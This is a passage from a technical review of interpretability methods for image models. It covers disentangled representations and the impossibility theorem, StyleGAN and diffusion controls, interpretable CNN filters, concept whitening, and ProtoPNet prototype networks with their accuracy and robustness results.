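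On 737,280 images of hearts, ovals and squares, the β-VAE scored 99.2%, InfoGAN 73.5% and an ordinary VAE 61.6%. Principal component analysis (PCA), a linear technique that finds the directions along which data vary most, scored 84.9%. Those directions do not generally line up with the factors, so the test may have been too lenient.

Most later methods built on the β-VAE because InfoGAN was unstable in training and often failed to discover many of the factors, according to *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (2018). This reputation was partly undeserved. In *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality* (2019), Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues raised InfoGAN's result on a revised score from 0.59 to 0.82 by training it better, which matched a leading VAE method. They then generated pairs of images that shared one code and trained another network to identify the shared code. Rewarding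 the generator for making this easy raised the score to 0.88. However, they chose the settings with the help of the true factors, which are not available for real photographs.

### Why unlabelled data cannot pick out the right axes

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method can guarantee disentanglement from unlabelled images alone. They showed that for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density, infinitely many invertible functions f give new variables f(z) with exactly the same distribution as z, even though every new variable depends on every old one.

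The simplest case has two factors. Suppose a generator draws digits from a width z₁ and a slant z₂, which are independent and each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Their joint density is (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2). This depends only on the distance from the origin, so a plot of many digits by width and slant is a round cloud that looks the same from every angle. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

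u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

Each new variable has variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so u₁ and u₂ are again independent normal variables.

A second generator could take u₁ and u₂ as inputs, rotate them back into z₁ and z₂, and produce the same images equally often. But raising u₁ by 1 would increase the width by 0.71 and reduce the slant by 0.71, so neither of its controls would have a single meaning. It would be impossible to tell which generator had the right axes from unlabelled digits alone, however many there were.

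InfoGAN's extra term does not distinguish between the two generators either. Anyone who knows u₁ and u₂ can calculate z₁ and z₂, so both generators preserve the same information about their codes. Lin and colleagues point out more generally that a completely entangled code can have infinite mutual information with the image. They attribute InfoGAN's reasonable results to implementation choices that stabilised training and in effect altered its objective.

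Independent factors form a round cloud only if they follow bell curves, but the proof also covers other distributions. It stretches each factor's scale until the factor follows a bell curve, rotates all the factors together, and then reverses the stretching. A network can multiply its representation by a matrix and undo the change in the next layer, but this result is stronger because the mixed variables also have the same distribution as the originals. Requiring the variables to be independent therefore doesn't rule out the mixed ones.

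The theorem concerns arbitrary data. Locatello and his co-authors accepted that real images might have structure that a suitable network would exploit. To do this, a method needs a built-in preference, called an *inductive bias*, that matches the data.

### Twelve thousand networks

To find out whether existing methods had the right biases, Locatello and colleagues trained six of them on seven sets of images, mostly synthetic pictures of shapes and objects. They tried six settings per method and repeated each one with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting weights. They then evaluated the resulting 12,600 networks with six scores. All six methods were VAEs, so the experiment did not test InfoGAN, although the theorem also applies to GANs.

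On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in the scores. Method and setting together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A run with a poor setting often beat one with a good setting because it had a luckier seed.

The team found no reliable way to recognise the good runs without labels. Redrawing error and the other label-free measures they tried did not consistently predict disentanglement. They also tried choosing a setting on one dataset and using it on another. When both the dataset and the score changed, the chosen setting did at least as well as a random choice in only 54.9% of trials. Lin and colleagues later had more success by selecting the network whose codes agreed best with those of all the others. On the shapes dataset, this raised InfoGAN's improved score from 0.88 to 0.92. The method assumes that good networks resemble one another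 more than bad ones do, which held on the two synthetic datasets they tested.

Many researchers expected disentangled representations to help a network learn later tasks from fewer examples. Locatello's team trained classifiers to recover the factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy after 100 examples by their accuracy after 10,000. Networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably do better on this ratio. On some datasets the more disentangled networks had higher accuracy overall, but the scores may partly measure how much information a representation contains. The negative result is also weaker than it looks, because few of the networks were well disentangled. The journal version, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), concludes more cautiously that disentanglement does not necessarily reduce the number of examples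 needed. It adds that different scores do not always identify the same networks as disentangled.

### Supplying the missing information

A small amount of extra information can be enough to find the right axes. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020), in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, trained networks on pairs of images that shared some factors and differed in others, as two nearby video frames do. In the digit example, a pair might have the same width and different slants. Only one number differs between the two images when the axes are width and slant, but both differ when the axes are rotated. A training method that assumes only one factor changed can therefore rule out the rotated axes without a label for which factor it was.

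Their theorem extends this to any number of factors, given unlimited data and a smooth, invertible relation between factors and images. In practice, the network finds the internal numbers that differ least between the two images and replaces each pair with its average. This forces the network to store the unchanged factors in those numbers. The researchers trained more than 15,000 networks on five datasets, including one of real images of a robotic arm. The networks reliably learned disentangled representations, and the team could select good ones without labels. The representations also helped with later tasks, including abstract visual reasoning and classification under changed conditions. In *Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees*, Shu, Chen and colleagues (2019) worked out what other kinds of partial information can guarantee, such as labels for a few factors or a ranking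 of two images by one factor.

Hinton's 2011 capsule network had depended on similar help, since it received the exact shift between two images. InfoGAN was originally attractive because it needed no such help.

Other researchers looked for mathematical assumptions that would make the factors *identifiable*, meaning that the data determine them except for their order and scale. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gave the first rigorous proof of this for a VAE. The proof requires an extra observed variable for each image. According to *I Don't Need u* (2021), it also requires infinite data, an infinitely flexible generator, and training that reaches the best possible solution.

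*Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) is the most direct reply to the impossibility theorem. It assumes that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions, if we treat the image as a point with one coordinate per pixel. Suppose a small increase in width moves this point by a, and a small increase in slant moves it by b, with a · b = 0. On the rotated axes, the movements are (a − b)/√2 and (a + b)/√2. Their scalar product is (|a|² − |b|²)/2, which is zero only if width and slant affect the image equally strongly. In that case both sets of axes satisfy the assumption, so for independent factors the paper also requires that at most one follow a bell curve. It extends the result to factors that are not independent, such as hair length and gender, provided that every combination of values can occur.

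This is better understood as an example of the assumptions that Locatello's team had said were necessary, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge to the impossibility result. It remains unclear how often factors in ordinary photographs act in perpendicular directions. *Mechanistic Independence* (2025) similarly replaces statistical assumptions with assumptions about how the factors produce the data. Some recent guarantees are also too weak to make a network readable. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) describes work that determines a representation only up to a simple change, such as a linear transformation. Such a guarantee would permit our rotation by 45 degrees, which is a linear transformation.

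### StyleGAN had usable controls without InfoGAN's term

Meanwhile, engineers were building GANs mainly for image quality. The most influential was StyleGAN, which Karras and colleagues published in 2019. In StyleGAN, a separate network first converts the noise z into an intermediate list of numbers w, which then adjusts the strength of the filters' outputs at every layer of the generator. It has no code with assigned variables and no mutual-information term, but moving along many directions in W, the space of possible w's, turned out to change the image in ways people could recognise.

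Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, found such directions by applying PCA to a trained network. As *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025) explains, they drew many random noise vectors, converted each into a w, and calculated the directions along which the w's varied most. They then moved w along one of these directions, often in only some of the layers, and looked at how the image changed. This gave them controls for viewpoint, age, lighting and time of day. The method also worked on BigGAN, another GAN built for image quality. BigGAN has no space W, so they applied PCA to the activations of an early layer instead.

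The method needs no labels or retraining, but a person must inspect each direction to decide what it does. Many of the directions also remained entangled. PCA ranks directions by how much variation they capture, and the largest variation in a set of faces need not correspond to a single nameable property.

*StyleSpace Analysis* (2020) found cleaner controls one step after W, in the individual numbers, called channels, that set the strength of each filter. A single channel often controlled one property of one region of the image, and adjusting it disturbed other properties less than moving through W did. The paper also shows how to use these channels to edit real photographs.

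Researchers had already found readable units in ordinary image classifiers, and StyleGAN showed that an image generator could have them too. The impossibility theorem still applies, so StyleGAN's architecture must contain some helpful bias, and nothing guarantees that a particular property has its own channel. This mattered little to people who wanted to edit a picture, because they could search thousands of channels in a high-quality generator for the few they needed. With InfoGAN, they had to choose the number and type of codes before training.

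### Diffusion models replaced GANs

GANs themselves then lost their lead to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. During training, the computer mixes a real image with random noise, and the network predicts the added noise. The error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual noise, so training doesn't need a second, competing network. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over hundreds of steps.

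In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) compared their diffusion models with leading GANs. Their main measure was FID, the distance between the statistics of real and generated images inside an image classifier, where lower is better. They also measured recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the model's outputs.

| Images (pixels) | GAN | GAN's FID | Diffusion FID | GAN's recall | Diffusion recall |
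|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 128 × 128 | BigGAN-deep | 6.02 | 2.97 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| ImageNet, 256 × 256 | BigGAN-deep | 6.95 | 4.59 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| ImageNet, 512 × 512 | BigGAN-deep | 8.43 | 7.72 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| Bedrooms, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN | 2.35 | 1.90 | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Horses, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2 | 3.84 | 2.57 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Cats, 256 × 256 | StyleGAN2 | 7.25 | 5.57 | 0.43 | 0.52 |

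Another GAN, LOGAN, came closer to the diffusion model on the smallest ImageNet images, with an FID of 3.36. The large differences in recall on ImageNet reflect GANs' known tendency to produce convincing images from only part of the range in the data. The diffusion model generated single flamingos and a tench without a person holding it, while BigGAN-deep's samples included neither. Dhariwal and Nichol also write that GANs are difficult to train and can collapse unless engineers choose their settings carefully.

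GANs remained faster, since they need only one pass through the network per image. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (2023) found that a later version, StyleGAN-XL, had also caught up in quality, with results comparable to those of a diffusion model with four times as many parameters (675 million against 166 million). Even so, the field moved to diffusion, which was easier to train and scale up.

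Interpretability played no part in this contest. BigGAN and StyleGAN were also unconstrained networks, and none of the measures in the table concerns disentanglement. But the switch to diffusion models removed the kind of input in which InfoGAN had put its codes. A basic diffusion model starts from noise with one number for each colour value of each pixel, or 196,608 numbers for a 256 × 256 colour image, and has no short list of inputs that anyone could assign meanings to.

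Dhariwal and Nichol controlled their model with a separate classifier, which they trained on noisy images. At each step they calculated which small change to the image would make the classifier more confident of the desired class, and adjusted the image in that direction. Stronger guidance made the images more convincing but less varied.

Most people now control image generators by typing a description. Some tasks still need separate, adjustable controls, which engineers add after training. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), a study of language models that also accept images, needed a generator whose dimensions it could vary independently. Earlier experiments of this kind used StyleGAN with GANSpace. The 2026 study instead used FLUX, a diffusion model that makes more realistic and varied images, with SliderSpace, a 2025 tool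 that automatically divides what a model can draw into named controls. SliderSpace extends Concept Sliders, small sets of additional weights that each adjust one property of the image. The study lists sparse autoencoders as another option.

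## CNNs whose filters were tied to object parts

Researchers had found readable units in image classifiers before StyleGAN. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) trained CNNs to recognise scenes without giving them object labels, and found units that detected particular objects. Scenes are made of objects, so detecting objects helps a network recognise scenes. A group at the University of California, Los Angeles later tried to make every filter in a high layer readable by training each one to respond to one part of one kind of animal, such as a cat's head.

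### Readable filters in ordinary networks

In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues measured how many filters in ordinary networks have a recognisable meaning. Using a large collection of images, they compared the regions where each filter responded most strongly with regions labelled as objects, parts, scenes, textures, materials or colours. A filter counted as interpretable if its regions and those of one label overlapped by as little as 4% of their combined area. By this standard, 71% of AlexNet's filters were interpretable, according to *LMPNet for Weakly-supervised Keypoint Discovery* (2025).

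The extended version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also compares single units with random mixtures of units. It reports that single units are significantly more interpretable than one would expect if the choice of axes were arbitrary. This fits the earlier point that ReLU gives training some tendency to align features with neurons.

Many filters still respond to a mixture of parts, such as a cat's head and its legs. In *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017) tried to remove these mixtures during training, without using part labels. DARPA's programme funded both this line of work and Network Dissection.

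### The filter loss and the mask

A filter's map of its responses is a grid of n × n numbers. Zhang's team defined n² templates, one for each place where the part might be, plus a blank template for images that don't contain it. The template T for a part at position μ has the value

t = τ · max(1 − βd/n, −1)

at each square, where d is the number of horizontal and vertical steps from μ, and τ and β are constants. The value is highest at μ and becomes negative further away. The blank template is −τ everywhere.

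Training adds a penalty for each filter, the *filter loss*:

Loss = −MI(X; T) = −Σ_T p(T) Σₓ p(x | T) log [p(x | T) / p(x)]

MI is the mutual information between the filter's maps X and the templates. InfoGAN used the same quantity to tie its codes to its images. The probability p(x | T) is proportional to exp(Σ xᵢⱼtᵢⱼ), so it is high when the map x is strong where the template T is positive and weak where T is negative.

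The loss is small if the map makes clear both whether the image belongs to the filter's category and where in the image the part is. If a filter responds to both cats and dogs, its map leaves the category unclear, and if it responds to both heads and legs, the map leaves the part's position unclear. The network assigns each filter to the category that activates it most, and the assignment can change during training.

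For example, a filter with an 8 × 8 map might be meant to respond only to a cat's head. With β = 4, the value used in the experiments, its template in units of τ is 1 at the head, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three, and −1 at four or more. Suppose the filter, early in training, responds to a photograph of a cat with strength 10 at the head, 6 in the square beside it, and 8 at a leg five steps from the head.

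The fit to the head template is 10 × 1 + 6 × 0.5 + 8 × (−1) = 5. A template centred on the leg fits worse, at 8 − 10 − 6 = −8. Training improves the fit to the template centred on the strongest response, here the head, so it weakens the response to the leg. Removing that response entirely would raise the fit to 13. For a photograph of a dog, training uses the blank template. A response of 4 to the dog's face has a fit of 4 × (−1) = −4, while no response has a fit of 0, so the filter learns not to respond.

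The network also has a *mask*, which is separate from the loss. It finds the strongest response, multiplies the map by the template for that position, and sets negative results to zero. In the cat photograph this leaves 10 at the head, 3 beside it and nothing at the leg (again in units of τ), so later layers never receive the leg response. The mask stays in place after training. It also keeps the strongest response in a picture of a dog, because the network has not yet classified the picture when the mask is applied.

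This procedure does not specify which part a filter should detect. A filter may come to detect the head, the legs, or a region with no name, such as where the tail joins the body. When the researchers inspected the filters of a cat network by hand, they labelled 56% of them as eyes and 33% as nose and mouth. In a horse network, 75% were torso filters.

### Clearer filters, with mixed effects on accuracy

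Zhang and his co-authors modified four CNNs, AlexNet, VGG-M, VGG-S and VGG-16. They made the filters in the top convolutional layer interpretable and added a second interpretable layer above it. The images came from three datasets with labelled body parts and covered 37 animal categories, counting all 200 bird species in one dataset as a single category. The networks had to distinguish one animal from random other images in the single-category tests and identify which of several animals was present in the multi-category tests.

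The *part score* is the share of images in which a filter's strongest responses overlap with its best-matching body part by more than 20% of their combined area. *Location instability* measures how much the distance between a filter's strongest response and landmarks such as the head varies from image to image, as a fraction of the image's diagonal. Lower instability is better. The table gives results for the six animals in the Pascal VOC Part dataset, with the ordinary network first in each pair.

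| Task | Network | Part score | Location instability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-category | AlexNet | 0.348 / 0.654 | 0.140 / 0.088 | 95.4% / 93.9% |
| Single-category | VGG-M | 0.357 / 0.708 | 0.141 / 0.088 | 96.8% / 94.2% |
| Single-category | VGG-S | 0.257 / 0.390 | 0.139 / 0.089 | 97.7% / 95.5% |
| Single-category | VGG-16 | 0.495 / 0.770 | 0.139 / 0.096 | 98.7% / 95.4% |
| Multi-category | VGG-M | 0.502 / 0.734 | 0.137 / 0.087 | 81.9% / 88.0% |
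| Multi-category | VGG-S | 0.435 / 0.601 | 0.138 / 0.082 | 78.2% / 86.1% |
| Multi-category | VGG-16 | 0.723 / 0.897 | 0.142 / 0.075 | 89.7% / 91.6% |

The filters became clearer in every case, but accuracy fell by 0.2 to 3.3 percentage points in all twelve single-category comparisons across the three datasets. In the largest drop, VGG-16's error rate more than tripled, from 1.3% to 4.6%.

Accuracy rose in all eight multi-category comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggested that giving filters a clear meaning early in training had made the rest of the learning easier. This may be right, but the interpretable networks also had a layer that the ordinary ones lacked, which could account for some or all of the gain.

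The journal version, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), includes a fairer baseline for location instability, an ordinary network with an extra ordinary layer. For VGG-16 on birds, that layer alone reduced the instability from 0.137 to 0.097, about two-thirds of the way to the interpretable network's 0.076. The interpretable networks still did better, but by less than in the original comparison.

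The journal version also separates the effects of the mask and the loss. In the top layer, networks with the mask but no filter loss had about the same instability as those with both (0.094 against 0.096 for VGG-16). The loss mattered more one layer down, where it reduced instability from 0.134 to 0.126. It also raised the share of each filter's activation that fell around its strongest response from 37% to 57%, and the mask removed the remaining 43%. The published part scores use maps after masking, which favors the interpretable networks because the ordinary ones had no mask.

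The mask guarantees that later layers receive only one region from each filter. The strength of the response could still carry other information, because a filter high in a CNN takes in a large area of the image. Its response at an animal's head, for example, may depend partly on the background. The layers above are as opaque as before, and Zhang and colleagues used a separate explanation method to estimate how much each part contributed to a decision. The interpretable networks were also slightly easier to fool with adversarial examples, which the team attributed to the networks ignoring textures.

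They listed several other limits. The method assumes one object per image, works only in high layers, and cannot represent textures. It also divides the filters among the categories. VGG-16 has 512 filters in its top layer, so many of ImageNet's 1,000 categories would get no filter of their own. The largest multi-category test had 30 categories.

### Filters for a whole class, and groups of filters

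Liang, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), mostly at Tsinghua University, tied filters to classes rather than object parts in *Training Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks by Differentiating Class-specific Filters*. They added a table of numbers between 0 and 1, with one entry for each pair of class and filter. In some rounds of training, the network multiplies each filter's output by its entry for the correct class. If the image shows a cat, only the outputs of filters with high entries for "cat" get through, and the network must recognise the cat from those. A penalty keeps most entries near zero, though similar classes may share filters. The other rounds of training and the finished network don't use the table.

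This network was about as accurate as an ordinary one on CIFAR-10 (91.9% against 91.7%), slightly better on six Pascal VOC animal classes (85.2% against 84.5%), and worse on ImageNet (67.8% against 69.8%). The paper describes the network's accuracy as comparable or slightly better, which the ImageNet result does not support.

Liang and colleagues also tested their labels by removing the filters assigned to "plane", after which the network could no longer recognise planes. An ordinary network could still recognise them after losing the 10% of its filters that responded most to planes. This is good evidence that the labels describe what the filters do. But the labels are not very informative, because a "plane" filter just below the output reveals little more than the answer "plane".

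Shen, Wei and colleagues, with Zhang as corresponding author, returned to object parts in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021). They objected that the earlier filters could represent only small "ball-like areas", which is consistent with templates that are positive only close to a single point. They wanted filters for irregular shapes and for regions such as the sky. Their method uses no templates and instead sorts the filters into groups, typically 5 or 16. It rewards the network when filters in the same group have similar maps and filters in different groups have different ones. The similarity of two filters is 1 plus the correlation between their maps. Training alternates between adjusting the weights and regrouping the filters.

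The resulting filters covered almost the whole image and were more consistent than those of 2017. They also reduced accuracy less. On single Pascal VOC animal categories, ResNet-18 scored 97.8% unmodified, 96.9% with the compositional method and 93.3% with the 2017 method. The last figure is useful because the 2017 tests left out residual networks. In multi-category tests, the compositional method lowered accuracy on three of four networks, so the gains of 2017 did not carry over reliably.

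Shen and colleagues also found that filters in ordinary CNNs were hardly more consistent than randomly shuffled maps. This seems to contradict Network Dissection, but the two studies measured different things. Network Dissection used only the strongest 0.5% of each filter's responses, while Shen's team lowered the threshold until the filters covered a given share of the image. A filter may respond most strongly to heads and more weakly to many other things.

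### Concept whitening

Rudin's group used labels to choose what each axis represents. Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, replaced batch normalisation, a standard component that gives each filter's output a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Their replacement also removes the correlations between filters, an operation called whitening.

Whitened data stay whitened under any rotation, which is the same ambiguity that made unsupervised disentanglement fail. Chen and colleagues resolved it with example images of each concept, such as beds or airplanes. Their method assigns each concept j an axis qⱼ, perpendicular to the others. It chooses the axes to maximise the average of qⱼ · z over the examples of concept j, summed over all concepts, where z is the whitened representation of an image. The examples can come from a separate dataset, so the main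 one doesn't need concept labels.

The paper reports accuracy similar to the original network's after one more pass through the training data. It also shows that in early layers, which can't yet represent anything complex, the "airplane" axis picked out white or silver objects on a blue background.

Chen's team wrote that the method sheds light on what a network is doing without fully explaining the computation. Unlike a concept bottleneck, it does not force the network to base its output on the concepts. A layer may have hundreds of axes, with only a few labelled. The next layer takes all of them as input, so in every such network the unlabelled axes can carry information past the labelled ones.

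### Whether selective filters cost accuracy

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, directly tested whether a network benefits from filters that prefer one class. They averaged each filter's response over its whole activation map and over all images of a class. They defined selectivity as (m − r)/(m + r), where m is the average for the class the filter responds to most strongly and r is the average for the other classes. A filter that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on the other classes scores 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. They then trained networks with a reward or penalty for selectivity, repeating each setting 20 times.

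Penalising selectivity did little harm. In ResNet-18 on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small images in 200 classes, the penalty raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6% while average selectivity fell from 0.35 to 0.22. On CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity almost to zero lowered accuracy by about two points. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy even at the weakest setting tested, and at a strong setting ResNet-18's accuracy fell to about 25%. Some filters in the smaller network had died, but preventing this did not restore its accuracy.

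This experiment does not test where a filter responds. Because the measure averages over the map, a filter that responds strongly to a cat's head can score the same as one that responds weakly all over the cat. A filter for eyes on any animal would be tied to a part and still have low class selectivity, so the result is not evidence against such filters.

Zhang's method does not produce filters for parts shared across categories. Its loss penalises a filter's responses to categories other than its own, on the assumption that cats' eyes and dogs' eyes look too different to share a filter. The 2017 paper left shared parts to future work. Leavitt and Morcos's result is therefore relevant to the category half of Zhang's loss and to all of Liang's method.

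Leavitt and Morcos's result is not decisive even for class-specific filters, because Liang's network matched its baseline on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-20, one of the networks whose accuracy Leavitt and Morcos had reduced by rewarding selectivity. The most likely explanation is that Liang's team changed only the last convolutional layer, where features are already close to the classes, and let classes share filters. Leavitt and Morcos usually applied their reward throughout the network, although applying it to only the last three layers also reduced accuracy. The drop in accuracy on ImageNet suggests that class-specific filters reduce accuracy more as the number of classes grows.

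The best evidence on the effect of parts alone comes from the single-category tests, in which filters don't have to be divided among many classes. In these tests on Pascal VOC, Zhang's method lost 1.5 to 3.3 points in the 2017 paper, and about 4.5 points when Shen's team applied it to ResNet-18. The compositional method, which has no category term in these tests, lost 0.6 to 1.5 points, though it had the advantage of starting from a fully trained ordinary network. Tying filters to parts thus seems to reduce performance by itself, but only by a fairly small amount when the parts can have any shape.

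### Surveys, and other routes to readable filters

These designs still appear in surveys. Ji and colleagues group Zhang's network, its compositional successor and Liang's method under "interpretable CNN filters", and *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) describes the first two alongside concept bottlenecks. But being cited in a survey doesn't show that a method is used. The compositional network came from Zhang's own circle, and it is unclear how far other groups have applied any of these methods to their own problems.

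The problem they addressed remains. *Can machine learning for quantum-gas experiments be explainable?* (2026), written for physicists, still states that a single filter in a trained CNN typically matches no single human concept. One response is to select good filters afterwards. LMPNet uses filters to find matching points on objects. Its paper reports that many filters learned only noise, so the method keeps only those that respond most strongly to each image.

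Other work has constrained filters for narrow tasks. *A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) trained readable filters to detect students who game a teaching program. Training kept finding the same filters, so only 210 of the 2,048 were usable, but the network performed about as well as an earlier model built from experts' knowledge. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) starts with a network whose weights carry out a known algorithm for recognising textures, then trains it on real images while limiting how much the weights can change.

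Work on object parts has continued mainly with prototypes, which are learned examples that a model compares with patches of an image. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2025) takes features from large pretrained vision models and finds the parts by clustering, so the filters in those models do not need to be interpretable.

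## Prototype networks, which justify a decision by pointing to similar examples

A prototype network compares an image with its prototypes and adds up the similarities as evidence for each class. Each prototype comes with its own picture, so a user can see which part of the new image the network matched to which part of an old one. With a filter, a person has to look through many images and guess what it detects. The best-known design, ProtoPNet, came from Rudin's group at Duke, and she cited it as evidence that a readable image classifier need not be less accurate.

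### From whole digits to parts of birds

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a forerunner of ProtoPNet for handwritten digits. An encoder compressed each image from 784 pixels to 40 numbers, which defined a point in a 40-dimensional space. The network calculated the squared distance from this point to each of 15 prototypes in the same space, and a final layer turned the distances into a probability for each digit. To keep the prototypes meaningful, the training loss penalized the distance from each prototype to its nearest training image and from each training image to its nearest prototype. A decoder converted each prototype into an image.

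This network classified 99.22% of the MNIST test images correctly, against 99.23% for an ordinary CNN. But each prototype stood for a whole image, and the decoder could not produce realistic images when trained on photographs.

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) solved both problems with ProtoPNet. It begins with the convolutional layers of a standard CNN, which turn a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid. Each square of the grid, or patch, holds a list of 128 to 512 numbers describing one region of the photograph, and each prototype is a list of the same length. The bird version has ten prototypes for each of the 200 species in CUB-200, the usual test set, or 2,000 in all.

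For each prototype p, the network finds the closest patch z in the new image and converts the distance into a similarity score:

s = log[(|z − p|² + 1) / (|z − p|² + ε)]

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The last layer multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species, so anyone can check its arithmetic.

Training first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. Penalties draw each image towards a prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. During this stage, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and any other species.

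In the next step, *projection*, the computer replaces each prototype with the network's representation of the nearest patch from a training image of the same species. Each prototype now corresponds exactly to part of a real photograph, so the network needs no decoder. Chen's team proved that projection can't change a correct prediction made with enough confidence if it moves the prototypes only slightly.

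Finally, training adjusts the last layer and pushes its negative weights towards zero, so the network relies less on evidence of the form "this is a jay because it doesn't look like a cardinal".

In an example with made-up numbers, a network distinguishes two species and has three prototypes, with ε = 0.0001. The new photograph shows a cardinal.

| Prototype | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity score |
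|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's head | 0.02 | 3.93 |
| Cardinal's wing | 0.10 | 2.40 |
| Blue jay's wing | 1.00 | 0.69 |

If each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and 0 for the other, the total is 3.93 + 2.40 = 6.33 for the cardinal and 0.69 for the blue jay. The softmax function turns these totals into a probability of about 99.6% for the cardinal. The user sees the new bird's head next to the head of a cardinal from the training set, which adds 3.93 points to the cardinal's total, and the two wings side by side, which add 2.40.

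### Accuracy on birds and cars

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six CNNs and compared each version with the same CNN without prototypes. They trained both on the same bird photographs, each cropped to the bird.

| CNN | With prototypes | Without prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
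| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two older networks and lowered that of the four newer ones by 0.3 to 3.5 points. On Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 points. These results seem solid. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained their own ProtoPNet, built on ResNet-34, and got 79.6% accuracy on birds.

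Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% on cropped birds and 91.4% on cars. Chen's team called this on par with some of the best networks of the time, but combining networks usually raises accuracy, and their table includes no combination of ordinary CNNs. On uncropped bird photographs, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8%, while the best single network in the comparison reached 86.5%. The combined version also has 30 prototypes per species, which makes it harder to interpret.

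Nobody has shown how well the design works on a much larger problem. In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) complained that the field had stagnated on these two datasets and that no prototype networks trained on ImageNet were available.

### Similar to the network, or similar to the eye

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these networks, explains why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable: its last layer is linear, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The architecture guarantees a linear last layer that receives only similarity scores, but an opaque CNN produces those scores. The squared distance of 0.02 in our example is between two lists of numbers, which may be close for reasons unrelated to what a person sees in the two pictures.

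Hoffmann and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first took photographs that ProtoPNet classified correctly and added noise too faint for people to notice, changing each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They chose the noise so that a prototype would match the wrong part of the bird. In one case, a prototype of a head matched the photographed bird's head before the change and its stomach afterwards, with a higher score. They moved at least one of the five strongest prototype matches in 99.5% of 200 test photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34.

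Ordinary CNNs are also vulnerable to this kind of noise, so the result mainly shows that prototypes do not remove a known weakness. The other experiment is more worrying because the problem it exposed could arise by accident. Hoffmann's team compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves faint marks that people hardly notice. The networks learned to use these marks, and classified 80% to 82% of test photographs correctly when the same species had compressed files, but only 45% to 50% when none did. An ordinary CNN might well have learned the same shortcut, but the prototype networks also produced explanations that showed matching heads and wings and gave no hint of the compression.

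Both problems have partial remedies. Training on noisy images reduced the success rate of the first attack to 34% and 27%, but accuracy fell from 76% to 56% for ResNet-18 and from 80% to 59% for ResNet-34. Compressing random training images from every species did much less harm to accuracy, which returned to between 76% and 78% on normal photographs. The similarity scores also became less erratic, though compression still affected them.

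*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) had already proposed a different fix, which adds a further explanation to each prototype after training. This may help users, but it means a network designed to be interpretable needs post-hoc interpretation to make its explanations clear.

### Whether people can spot mistakes

A prototype explanation might still be useful if it helped people notice when the network was wrong. Kim, Meister and colleagues tested this in *HIVE* (2021) with 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies, comparing ProtoPNet with three other methods. Grad-CAM is a post-hoc tool that makes a heatmap for an ordinary CNN. BagNet is interpretable by design and also makes heatmaps, by adding up evidence from small regions. ProtoTree, an attempt to simplify ProtoPNet, arranges prototypes in a decision tree,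 where each step checks whether one prototype is present in the image. It has 511 decision points in place of ProtoPNet's 2,000 prototypes and takes at most ten steps per image.

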